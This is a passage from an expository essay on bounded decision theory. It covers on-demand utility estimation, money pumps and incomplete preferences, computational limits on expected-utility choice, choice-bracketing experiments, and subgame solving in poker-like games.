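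The rule can also be used to check separate estimates against each other. If the tenant's first impression is that flat B is worth +1, but the three lines average −1.5, at least one of the numbers has to change. The rule does not determine which, and the first impression might reflect something the table leaves out, such as the garden.

This fits on-demand estimation well, since the agent no longer needs a value for every world. But to prove that an agent's preferences correspond to probabilities and values of this kind, Bolker assumed that the agent ranks every proposition in the model against every other, including many it will never have to consider. Schwarz's textbook model follows Jeffrey's rule but is less demanding, because it allows the utility function to be partial.

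### Demski's button

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) uses the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to challenge a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, a rational agent's preferences assign a number to each world, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. Demski thinks an agent should instead start with the things it can think about, so someone who cares about their family shouldn't need to work out which arrangements of quarks count as a family.

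He uses an example to show how restrictive the computability requirement is. An agent can push a button on any day. Pushing it is worth 10, regardless of the day, and never pushing it is worth −10. A history is a string of digits, with 0 for each day without a push and 1 for the day of the push. A computer given the string 0001… can stop at the fourth digit and return 10. Given an endless string of zeros, it can never stop, because the next digit might always be a 1. So no general procedure can compute the utility of every history, even though the preference can be stated in one sentence.

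An agent that values propositions doesn't need to compute the utility of a whole history. If p is its probability that it will ever push the button, its expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/4 to pushing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pushing. Then p starts at 1/2 and the expected utility at 0. After one day without a push, p falls to 1/3 and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two days they are 1/5 and −6, and after three days 1/9 and about −7.8. Each update takes a line of arithmetic. Pushing the button immediately has a utility of 10, so the agent should do that.

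Demski doesn't claim that this solves the harder puzzles about procrastination. Suppose pushing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, so it is worth 9 on the first day, 9.5 on the second and 9.9 on the tenth. Waiting one more day is always an improvement, so there is no best day to push, yet waiting forever is the worst outcome. Demski would like to base the agent's expectations on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements with limited computation. He admits that an agent using it might put off pushing forever while still believing that it would push eventually.

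One reviewer of the essay agreed that agents should be able to care about people without defining them in terms of quarks, but thought the Jeffrey-Bolker theory offered only a hint of how. A full account would have to specify what language the propositions are in and how the agent revises their values as it learns. The reviewer also pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that addresses the problem while keeping a utility function, so the problem doesn't by itself require giving up utility functions.

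The reviewer's main counterexample concerns computability. Suppose a random process chooses a computer program by tossing a coin for each digit of the code, and pushes the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. The agent can compute the probability of a push by any given day, because only finitely many programs can halt by then. But the probability that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program ever halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. The agent can't compute the utility of a whole history or the expected utility of the process, so switching from worlds to propositions hasn't helped.

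This refutes the suggestion that values of propositions are always easier to compute than values of worlds. The problem is less serious for an agent that only has to make a choice. Suppose the agent can swap the process for a guaranteed 3. It should refuse if the probability of a push is above 0.65, since 20 × 0.65 − 10 = 3. The agent can run more and more programs and add up the probabilities of those that have halted. If the total passes 0.65, it can stop and refuse without knowing the exact probability. If the total seems stuck at 0.6, the agent can't tell how many of the remaining programs will halt later, and has to guess.

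In a later comment, Demski said that he had set up a "false dichotomy" for illustration. He had combined three points: beliefs can be about events instead of worlds, utilities can be too, and preferences that are impossible to compute for whole worlds then seem less strange. Someone can accept the first two points and still doubt that anyone has preferences like the one about the button. On-demand estimation needs only the second point, that utilities can be about events.

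### Estimating only the chosen option

An agent that maximises expected utility has to value even the options it rejects. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) propose a standard of rationality that does not require this. The first of two problems they raise for the usual theory is that some values take too long to compute. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The usual theory requires the agent to calculate the digit before choosing, which nobody can do. Taking 0.6 seems sensible if the agent can't predict the digit better than chance.

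In the other problem, the value of an option depends on whether the agent takes it. Option a₀ is worth 1/2. Option a₁ is worth 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ in this problem, and 0 otherwise. If an ideal agent knows it will choose a₀, it knows that a₁ is worth 1, so it should choose a₁. If it knows it will choose a₁, then a₁ is worth 0 and it should choose a₀. No deterministic agent can know the values of both options and choose the better one, so a complete list of values is impossible here, however much time the agent has.

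Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions, each with finitely many options. In round t, the agent chooses an option and states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get. It then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The agent doesn't estimate the value of the options it rejects, and the theory doesn't define what reward they would have given.

The agent also has a set of hypotheses, which are rules for making decisions. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The set might contain every rule a computer can run within a given time. The agent must satisfy two conditions.

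The first condition is that the agent doesn't overestimate on average in the long run. If the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds is above zero, the excess must disappear as T grows. This condition isn't enough alone, because an agent could satisfy it by always estimating 0 and choosing badly.

The other condition is that the agent must have a reason to reject any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate. To get one, the agent has to test the hypothesis infinitely often by following its recommendation. A hypothesis's record is the total reward received in its tests so far minus the total reward promised. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, its record in those rounds must fall without limit. For example, if a hypothesis promises 0.9 and the agent receives only 0.5, the record falls by 0.4 at each test, so the agent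 may ignore its promises. If a hypothesis always keeps its promises, the agent can reject it only finitely many times.

### Betting on the digits of π

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a series of bets. In round t, the agent chooses between a sure payment xₜ and the value of the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. Suppose that half of these digits are ones in the long run and that the agent can't predict them better than chance.

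One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly xₜ. Its record stays at 0, so after some point the agent's estimate must be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2, say 0.49. Each test adds 0.01 to its record on average. Random variation can outweigh this gain at first, but after a million tests the expected record is 10,000, while random variation is typically only about 500. The record therefore rises without limit, and after some point the agent's estimate must be at least 0.49. The same reasoning works for any other promise below 1/2, such as 0.499.

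The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of 1/2 and xₜ. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. It can do this only by betting on the digit when xₜ is below 1/2 and taking the sure payment when xₜ is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Suppose xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6. Always taking the sure payment earns 0.45 on average, and always betting on the digit earns 0.5. The agent must learn to bet when xₜ is 0.3 and take the payment when xₜ is 0.6, which earns 0.55 on average.

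The general guarantee covers any series where, in each round, the agent can quickly calculate a value Lₜ and some quick calculation can identify an option with a reward of at least Lₜ. In the long run, the agent's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. The same holds if the option's reward is random, or unpredictable for an agent with limited computation, and Lₜ is its expected reward. If all the options are lotteries like this, the agent learns to choose the one with the highest expected reward, as an expected utility maximiser would, without ever having to state a value for each lottery.

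The guarantee also solves the problem of a₀ and a₁. A hypothesis that recommends a₀ and promises a reward of 1/2 is always accurate, so the agent must learn to get 1/2 on average. Since a₁ yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must choose a₀ in almost every round, and it never has to decide what a₁ would have yielded.

Researchers who study learning often judge an agent by its regret, which is how much more reward it would have received from another option. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which minimising regret lowers the agent's reward. If the agent always chooses a₁, it receives 0.75 but would have received 1 from a₂, so its regret is 0.25. If it always chooses a₂, both options give only 0.25, so its regret is 0. The example is artificial, but it supports their decision to judge agents only by the rewards they receive.

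### Building such an agent

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can meet both conditions by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero.

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its balance if that is lower.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent earned.
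4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money and can't bid until it has saved up more allowance. The allowances ensure that it eventually gets another chance, however badly it has done. They also limit how much the agent can overestimate, because hypotheses can lose only the money they have received. The total allowance per round must shrink towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowance must still add up to infinity over time.

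One allowance that works is 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. After a million rounds, the allowances total only about 24, so the agent has overestimated by at most 0.000024 per round on average. But the tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to bid 0.5. Replacing n with its square root reduces this to fewer than 700 rounds, so the agent can test new hypotheses sooner, but it raises the limit on average overestimation after a million rounds to about 0.0033.

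The agent also needs more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different one and forecast a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis or have a reason to reject it. In the auction, the extra time can grow very slowly, but the agent always needs some.

### Limits of the theory

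These guarantees all concern the long run. An agent could choose terribly for its first billion rounds and still satisfy both conditions, because a finite number of mistakes doesn't affect a long-run average. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't determine the odds at which someone should bet on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It also doesn't help a tenant who will rent only four or five flats in their life. The tenant could treat choosing a flat as one of many decisions about money, noise and travel, but would then have to judge which past decisions are relevant, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory.

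The agent is also short-sighted, because it aims for the highest reward in the present round, whatever happens later. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.6 now but leaves only options that give 0.1 from then on, while another gives 0.5 now and leaves both options available in the next round. The agent may learn to take the 0.6. It would still meet the guarantee, which compares its reward in each round only with the options available in that round. A designer could avoid this by letting the agent choose among long plans and rewarding it once per plan, but then it would have far fewer rounds to learn from.

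The theory also assumes that the agent observes a numerical reward after every choice. A program that bets money can read its reward from its account. A tenant who has lived in flat B for a year knows about the trains and the neighbours, but still has to decide how good the year was. So the agent doesn't need values for options it never takes, but it does need a way to value the outcomes it gets. If people construct that value when asked, the reward may depend on how they are asked, and the agent will learn to choose whatever scores well when people are asked that way.

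## Do values estimated one choice at a time stay consistent?

An agent that values options only as it meets them may judge them by different standards, and it can then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose a tenant scores three new flats from 1 to 3 on each of three attributes, where 3 is best.

| | Location | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Flat C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

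The tenant compares A with B on location and prefers A. They compare B with C on cost and prefer B, then compare C with A on size and prefer C. If they start in flat A, they will pay £10 to swap it for C, £10 to swap C for B, and £10 to swap B for A. They are then back in flat A with £30 less. Economists call a series of trades like this a money pump.

Looking at more attributes doesn't necessarily help. A tenant who checks all three and picks the flat that is better on most of them has the same circular preferences, because A beats B on location and size, B beats C on location and cost, and C beats A on size and cost. A tenant who goes by the largest single difference prefers B to A, A to C and C to B, which is the same cycle in reverse.

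Subtracting one flat's total from another's can't produce a circle, because the differences A − B, B − C and C − A always add up to zero. Here every total is 6, so a tenant who weighs the attributes equally would be indifferent and pay nothing. Estimating only the difference between two options therefore avoids circles if the estimate is accurate and covers everything that differs. If the tenant makes a new error in each comparison, the preferences can still form a circle.

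### Storing the scores

The tenant can prevent circular preferences by scoring each flat once and using that saved score in every comparison. Three fixed numbers can always be put in order, even if the method that produced them was poor.

The order can still be wrong. Suppose the tenant scores each flat on whatever struck them first at the viewing, which was location for A (3), size for B (1) and cost for C (2). They rank A first, then C, then B. But if cost matters to them twice as much as each of the other attributes, the full scores are 7 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C, which reverses the ranking. Nobody can pump money out of this tenant, but they will choose the worst of the three flats. Similarly, the students who priced an unpleasant sound gave orderly prices that depended on an arbitrary first number.

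The protection also lasts only while the scores stay the same. A tenant who rescores the flats whenever their mood changes may pay to move from A to B one month and pay to move back the next.

### Options the agent can't compare

Sometimes an on-demand agent has no preference between two options because it hasn't compared them or because the comparison was inconclusive. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), distinguishes this from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one if it gains a dollar, but someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap. Preferences with such gaps violate completeness, so no expected utility function can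 represent them.

Gaps seem to make an agent vulnerable to a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Using Thornley's example, someone who owns the egg and the dollar swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they have lost a dollar.

The tenant who went round the three flats preferred each new flat to the last, but the owner of the egg didn't prefer what they were offered in either swap and could have refused either one. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an owner who has traded the egg and the dollar for the album won't then trade the album for the egg alone.

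Thornley argues that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the rule excludes Y. This forces the agent to act against its preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then Z is also worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given up X for a choice between two worse options.

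The agent can follow the rule without remembering every option it has turned down. If it has turned down both X and Y and prefers X, it can forget Y, because anything worse than Y is also worse than X.

Knowing the trades in advance is a strong assumption for an on-demand agent. Suppose a tenant turns down a flat at £700 a month and takes a one-year lease elsewhere. When the lease ends, the only flat on the market is the one they turned down, and it now costs £800. The rule forbids both renting that flat and having no home, so the tenant has no permitted option. Thornley attributes losses in such cases to the agent's ignorance, not to its incomplete preferences. That defends incomplete preferences against the charge that they are irrational, but the tenant still needs a rule that works when unexpected choices arise.

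Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a formal rule for comparing whole plans. At each point, the agent finds the plans acceptable by its present preferences. If there are several, it avoids any that it would earlier have rejected as strictly worse than another. The agent therefore uses the past only to break ties, and the rule never requires it to choose against a preference.

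Petersen's results require preferences to contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, a condition known as Suzumura consistency. Under this condition, no series of trades with known results can force a sure loss on the agent, even if it never looks ahead. Its preferences can still allow losses, such as the lost dollar, which it can avoid only by planning. Petersen proves that an agent that plans by his rule avoids these too. The result extends to uncertain outcomes, but if the agent simply makes a new plan at each step, the probability of an event must also not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

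The tenant with circular preferences fails Petersen's condition. Thornley's rule would still limit their loss to £10. Having left A for C, they may not take B, because they prefer A to B. But they also prefer B to C, so the rule makes them act against a preference, which it does not do when preferences only have gaps.

### Do the gaps survive?

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that no theorem supports a common claim in AI safety, that an agent must maximise expected utility or else choose a strategy that is worse than another in some way and better in none. The representation theorems don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns inferior policies, but it assumes complete preferences. A commenter objected, mostly on terminology, that Thornley defines "coherence theorem"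 too narrowly, since the phrase can cover any result that derives some kind of consistency from avoiding some kind of loss.

A more substantial objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better to fill them. John Wentworth once described an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and he saw nothing wrong with it. But in *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that such an agent is choosing an inferior strategy.

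Wentworth and Lorell treat the agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose one member wants anchovy slices and the other wants mushroom slices. If a coin lands heads, someone will offer three anchovy slices for one mushroom slice, and if it lands tails, three mushroom slices for one anchovy slice. If the members wait for the toss, one of them will veto whichever trade comes up. If they agree beforehand to accept either trade, each gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 slice on average. The committee then trades one topping for the other, as an agent with complete preferences would. They conclude that a system that exploits all such opportunities will end up without serious gaps in its preferences.

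The example shows that vetoing trades one at a time can be a bad policy, but an agent that follows Petersen's rule wouldn't do that if it knew about the coin. Refusing both trades is worse for anchovy and for mushroom than accepting both, so the rule excludes it. An agent that doesn't know about the coin could still refuse whichever trade comes up and miss the gain.

In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic raised the related worry that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan, so the gaps in its preferences disappear as soon as it starts. Petersen replied that picking an option doesn't show a preference for it. An agent that can't compare B with either A or A+, an improved version of A, may pick B from the three today and A+ tomorrow. He also proves that when an agent meets options it had never thought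 of, its past choices can settle some later ones, but some gaps always remain.

The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, because the proposal depends on what such a system does after picking a plan. It matters less for avoiding money pumps, since the agent avoids the loss under either description.

### Which utility functions can an agent apply everywhere?

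An agent that applied a single utility function to every decision would have no circles or gaps in its preferences. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara investigates which utility functions an agent with limited time could use this way. Camara considers decisions with many parts, such as an investor's choices about n assets. For each part, the agent picks one gamble from a short list. With 50 parts and two gambles in each, a list of 100 gambles describes the whole decision, but there are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or over a quadrillion.

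Camara looks at the agent's choices across all such decisions, and across all choices between two complete combinations. He uses three conditions:

- The choices are rational if they always maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, which need not match what the agent really wants.
- They are tractable if a computer could make them in polynomial time.
- They are symmetric if it makes no difference which part a result comes from, as when a pound from one asset is as good as a pound from another.

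He proves that choices that meet all three conditions must come from an additively separable utility function,

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ),

where xᵢ is the result of part i. The agent can then value 100 gambles separately and ignore the quadrillion combinations. Economists call this narrow choice bracketing, which means making each choice as if the others did not exist.

This is a severe restriction. An investor who cares only about total income has a utility of the form f(x₁ + x₂ + …), which splits into a sum only if f is a straight line. An investor with a straight-line f is risk-neutral, and values a 50% chance of £100 as highly as a certain £50. So investors who dislike risk and care only about their total income can't always maximise expected utility in a reasonable time.

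The proof shows that an agent that could do so could also solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Suppose the host of a party has to turn each of n switches on or off, including those for the heating and the music. Every guest makes two requests, such as "heating on" and "music off", and is content if the host meets at least one. A guest picked at random will rate the evening. Each switch is one part of the decision, and it scores 1 if its setting meets one of that guest's requests and 0 otherwise. The host's utility is the largest of these scores, so expected utility equals the share of guests who are content. A host who could maximise it for any guest list could solve MAX 2-SAT, for which no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, that is, unless computers can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions they can check in polynomial time.

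Camara extends this argument to every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum. For any such function, there are values a and b for which

u(a, a, …) + u(b, b, …) ≠ u(a, b, …) + u(b, a, …),

with the other parts held fixed. If utility is the square root of total income, a is 1, b is 0 and the other parts pay nothing, the left side is √2 + 0, or about 1.41, and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2. Camara uses this inequality to construct a decision whose best choice would solve MAX 2-SAT or an equally hard problem, which in the party example amounts to finding the settings that please the fewest guests.

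As with the knapsack, the host can easily value any one setting of the switches, but finding the best one is hard.

### When some parts depend on others

Symmetry makes sense for money from different assets, but not for a shopper choosing between coats and soup. Without it, Camara's result allows some parts to affect each other's value. To measure how much they do, he draws a diagram with a dot for each part. He connects two dots with a line if, even with every other part held fixed, the utility function can't be written as a sum of one term for each of the two parts. The diagram's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all connected to each other, that can be made by deleting dots or lines and merging connected dots. The utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of parts.

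For example, a shopper might consider cereal, milk and jam together, ground beef and chicken together, and napkins by themselves. The shopper can then search each small group separately. The logarithm appears because each extra part in a group multiplies the search time. With 1,000 parts in total, a group of ten parts with two options each has 1,024 combinations, which is still manageable.

Another example is someone choosing a city and which products to buy, such as snow boots and petrol. How much they value each product depends on the city, but not on the other products. They can therefore work out the best purchases for each city and then compare the cities. With ten cities and 20 products, each of which they can buy or leave, there are over ten million combinations, but this method takes only 400 product valuations and a comparison of ten totals. Camara calls the general method dynamic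 choice bracketing.

He proves that rational and tractable choices must come from a Hadwiger separable utility function. Conversely, if a utility function is Hadwiger separable and the agent can efficiently compute the value of single outcomes, then the agent can tractably maximise the function's expected value when it is free to choose each part independently. These results allow the agent to use a stored hint that depends on the length of the decision's description but not on its contents, so precomputing this kind of general information doesn't remove the restriction.

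### Consistent, tractable and close to optimal

An agent whose true objective isn't separable can still make tractable choices that satisfy the expected utility axioms by acting on a separable utility function instead. But Camara shows that for many objectives, this can lead to very bad choices.

Suppose an investor's objective is the square root of total income, and they must choose one of two prizes for each of 100 assets. Each prize is worth 1. The shared prize has a probability of 2/102, and all assets with it pay out at the same time. The separate prize has a probability of 1/102, and no two assets pay it at the same time.

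An investor with an additive utility function compares the prizes one asset at a time and always takes the shared prize, because it is twice as likely. This gives them a 2/102 chance of winning 100. Their true objective is the square root of their winnings, so its expected value is 10 × 2/102, or about 0.20. Taking the shared prize for one asset and separate prizes for the other 99 would give an expected value of 101/102, or about 0.99. With 10,000 assets, the additive investor gets only about 2 per cent of the best value.

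Other additive functions don't solve the problem. Those that value 1 above 0 lead to the same choices here, and the rest fail on a similar decision. Hadwiger separable functions fail too, because they must be additive over some large group of parts, and Camara can construct the decision from that group. As the number of parts grows, the fraction of the best value that a rational and tractable agent can guarantee falls to zero.

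A simple greedy rule does much better. The agent decides one part at a time, taking its earlier decisions into account and assuming that later parts will yield nothing. In the example, it takes the shared prize for the first asset. For the second, another shared prize would raise the square root from 1 to 1.41 with probability 2/102, which adds about 0.83/102, while a separate prize adds 1/102. The agent therefore takes the separate prize for this and every remaining asset, which is the best possible combination. Camara proves that the rule gets at least half of the best possible value whenever the objective never falls as results improve and has diminishing returns.

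But the greedy rule violates the expected utility axioms, because no gain in later parts can make up for even a tiny loss in the first. This breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that any option ranked between a better and a worse one is exactly as good as some mixture of the two. Camara calls the result a choice trilemma. For many objectives, an agent's choices can be any two of tractable, rational and close to optimal, but not all three.

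An agent can also compute both the greedy choice and the choice of a rational, tractable rule, then take whichever does better by the agent's true objective. This agent never does worse than the rational rule and always gets at least half of the best value, but no single utility function explains all its choices.

Such an agent isn't necessarily open to a money pump. If a trader offers it one complete combination in exchange for another, it can calculate which has the higher expected value and refuse any swap that would make it worse off. It becomes inconsistent when it has to search a huge number of combinations and misses the best one. The tenant's circle was a different kind of inconsistency, caused by comparing two flats badly.

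### What the theorems assume

Camara's proofs that some choices are intractable, unlike his proofs that others are tractable, depend on unproven conjectures. The result for symmetric choices requires only that P and NP are different, which 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed. The trilemma also requires that NP-hard problems remain intractable even with hints of polynomial length prepared in advance. The result that rational and tractable choices must be Hadwiger separable relies on the strongest conjecture, the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis. It implies that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, in less than exponential time, even with such hints. Camara says it is unclear whether he needs the two stronger conjectures.

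The theorems concern how computing time grows as problems get larger, so they don't show that any particular decision is hard. For a single decision, or any finite collection of them, a program can store the best answers and look them up. An agent with only ten two-way choices can check every combination. Polynomial time can also be far too long in practice, and even adding two long numbers is hard for people. The theorems also don't measure the difficulty of particular problems, which affected how well people did in the knapsack experiment.

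Another limitation is that Camara's definition of rationality requires the best choice every time. Suppose a method takes a minute for 99 per cent of decisions and a year for the rest. An agent could stop after a minute and guess if it hasn't found the answer. In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara accepts that this may be perfectly reasonable, though not rational in the standard sense, because the guesses may be wrong. He takes this as a reason to look for a more flexible definition of rationality. Gooen's argument for on-demand utilities needs only decent estimates, so the theorems don't refute it, but the resulting choices may not fit any utility function exactly.

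### Do people decide each part separately?

Narrow bracketing does no harm when the parts of a decision don't affect each other's value. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) gives the example of someone who chooses how much to work and what to eat. If their utility is linear in money and separable in work and food, they can make the two choices independently and do as well as if they made them together.

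When the parts do interact, the loss can be large. Suppose a shopper wants equal numbers of apples and oranges and has a £6 voucher for each of two shops. Apples cost £1 and oranges £2 in the first shop, and the prices are reversed in the second. A narrow bracketer, who considers each shop separately, buys two of each fruit in both shops and gets four apples and four oranges in total. A broad bracketer, who considers both shops together, buys only the cheaper fruit in each and gets six of each.

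Ellis and Freeman (2023), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, tested people on problems like this in three experiments. Participants invested in risky assets, divided money between two strangers, or shopped for goods whose values the experimenters had set. According to the appendix, the investment experiment had 99 participants and the one with strangers had 102. Each person made five decisions, each with one or two parts. The experimenters picked one decision at random to pay out, so that only parts of the same decision could affect each other.

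Ellis and Freeman could run their tests without knowing how much risk or inequality people would accept. A narrow bracketer should make the same choice from a set of options whether that set is offered alone or as half of a larger decision. A broad bracketer's combined results should be consistent from one decision to the next, and they should never pick a combination when another available one would give them more of one good and no less of the other.

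Across the experiments, 40 to 43 per cent of participants passed only the test for narrow bracketing, and 0 to 15 per cent passed only the test for broad bracketing. The rest failed both. Ellis and Freeman then looked for the model that best described each person's choices, allowing for some mistakes and giving less credit to models that would fit almost any choices.

| Best description | All participants | Range across experiments |
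|---|---|---|
| Narrow bracketing | 74% | 68–78% |
| Broad bracketing | 13% | 6–13% |
| Partly narrow | 6% | 3–9% |

The overall figure for broad bracketing looks slightly too high, since it equals the highest figure from any single experiment, but narrow bracketing is clearly far more common. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less on average than broad bracketers from the two-part decisions.

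Bracketing also affects what someone's choices reveal about their values. In one part of a decision, participants divided $16 between two strangers, giving them $6.80 and $9.20 on average. The narrow bracketers gave $7.75 and $8.25 on average, while the broad bracketers gave $14 and $2. In the other part, the broad bracketers gave the first stranger nothing and the second $12, so each stranger received $14 in total. Someone who saw only the $16 part might have taken the overall average as a sign that participants cared little about equality, and would have concluded that the broad bracketers cared least, even though they achieved perfect equality across both parts.

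Inattention explains only some of the narrow bracketing. In online follow-up experiments, a prompt to look at both parts led more people to do so but had little effect on how many bracketed broadly. In one version of the investment task, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen enough information to combine the parts and still didn't. A similar share in the shopping task used a calculator to work out the value of bundles they could get only by combining both parts.

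Camara's theorems predict bracketing when there are many parts. Intractability can't directly explain these results, because two parts are easy to combine. People may be applying a habit that suits supermarkets with hundreds of products, where no one could consider every combination. They could also have misunderstood how the two parts combined, which would lead to the same choices.

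## Does deciding on demand work against other players?

Deciding each part of a problem separately can lead to bad decisions when the parts affect each other's value. Against an opponent, two situations can affect each other even if no single game contains both, because the opponent chooses which one to enter. A player can ignore this in games like chess, where both players see everything, and solve each position when it arises. A player who does the same in games like poker can lose heavily, unless they keep track of what the opponent could have earned by entering a different situation.

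### Games where nothing is hidden

Someone taking over a chess game at move 30 needs to know where the pieces are, whose turn it is and a few details such as which side can still castle. They don't need to know what would have happened after a different opening, because the best move depends only on what can still follow. Game theorists call a position and everything that can follow it a subgame. Every chess position has a single value under perfect play, and Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) note in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* that the same is true in any fully visible two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

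A player can therefore work out a strategy on demand and forget it afterwards, which saves memory. According to *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013), splitting a game of S positions halfway through leaves pieces of about √S positions each, so a computer could solve a game with a trillion positions while holding only about a million at a time. Researchers have solved checkers, which has 5 × 10²⁰ positions. Two-player limit Texas hold'em poker has over 500 times fewer, but nobody had solved it when the paper was written. The methods of the time had to hold the whole strategy at once, which would have taken hundreds of terabytes.

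### Why hidden information changes this

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors in turn, and the first conceals their choice until the second has chosen. If the second player believes that the first picks each option a third of the time, then rock, paper and scissors all have an average result of 0. A second player that values its options on demand would find them tied and might always play rock. But a first player who expected this would win every time by playing paper.

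The three values were correct, but the second player couldn't work out from them that it should mix the options evenly. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and here that requires both to choose at random. Brown and colleagues point out that with hidden information, the value of an action can depend on how often the player chooses it. Bluffing in poker, for example, works only if the player doesn't do it too often. So an agent can't work out what a bluff is worth in its present position until it has decided how often it would bluff there, including with other cards it might have held.

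Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate a further problem with a coin. It lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees the result. The owner can sell the coin or play. If the owner plays, the other player guesses how the coin landed. These are the owner's winnings, which the guesser pays:

| | Heads | Tails |
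|---|---|---|
| Owner sells | +$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Owner plays, guess is heads | −$1 | +$1 |
| Owner plays, guess is tails | +$1 | −$1 |

If the guesser says heads with probability h, playing is worth 1 − 2h dollars to the owner when the coin is heads and 2h − 1 dollars when it is tails. A guesser who always says heads loses 75 cents on average, because the owner sells on heads and plays on tails. One who always says tails loses 25 cents on average. The guesser does best by saying heads a quarter of the time. Playing is then worth 50 cents on heads and −50 cents on tails, the same as selling, so the owner averages 0 whatever they do.

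If we swap the two selling prices, so that the owner gets 50 cents for tails and pays 50 cents to be rid of heads, the guesser should now say heads three quarters of the time. The prices determine which coins an owner would want to play with, so they affect how the guesser should play even though the guessing part is unchanged and the guesser acts only after the owner has decided not to sell.

### Keeping track of the opponent's alternatives

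Poker programs often start with a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and improve parts of it during play. In Brown and Sandholm's blueprint for the original coin game, the owner plays three quarters of the time on heads and half the time on tails. The guesser says heads half the time, tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits, which gives the owner a dollar. Against this guesser, playing is worth 0 to the owner on heads and 50 cents on tails. An owner who took full advantage would sell on heads, play on tails and average 50 cents.

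Researchers call it unsafe to improve the guesser's part by assuming that the owner has followed the blueprint. Under that assumption, a coin that reaches the guesser is heads 60 per cent of the time, so the guesser should always say heads. But always saying heads loses 75 cents, as we have seen, which is worse than the blueprint. The guesser's calculation would be right if the owner stuck to the blueprint, but the owner has no reason to.

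Burch and colleagues' repair, called re-solving, doesn't rely on a belief about what the opponent has done so far. It works as follows.

1. For each piece of private information the opponent might have, record the most they could earn by entering this part of the game against the blueprint. In the example, this is 0 for heads and 50 cents for tails.
2. Construct a modified game that begins by giving the opponent one of these pieces of information at random. The opponent can either take the recorded amount and stop, or continue into the real subgame.
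3. Solve the modified game, use the player's half of the solution and discard the opponent's half.

The recorded amounts are counterfactual values, meaning what the opponent would earn with each coin or hand if they tried to reach this point, however unlikely they were to do so. In the modified game, the opponent can always take the recorded amount, and the player can always prevent them from earning more by using the blueprint. So in the solution, the opponent can't earn more than the recorded amount by continuing, whatever they hold.

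Burch and colleagues prove that if none of the opponent's what-if values at the start of the subgame rises, the exploitability of the whole strategy doesn't rise either. Exploitability is how much more a strategy loses to the best possible opponent than an optimal strategy would.

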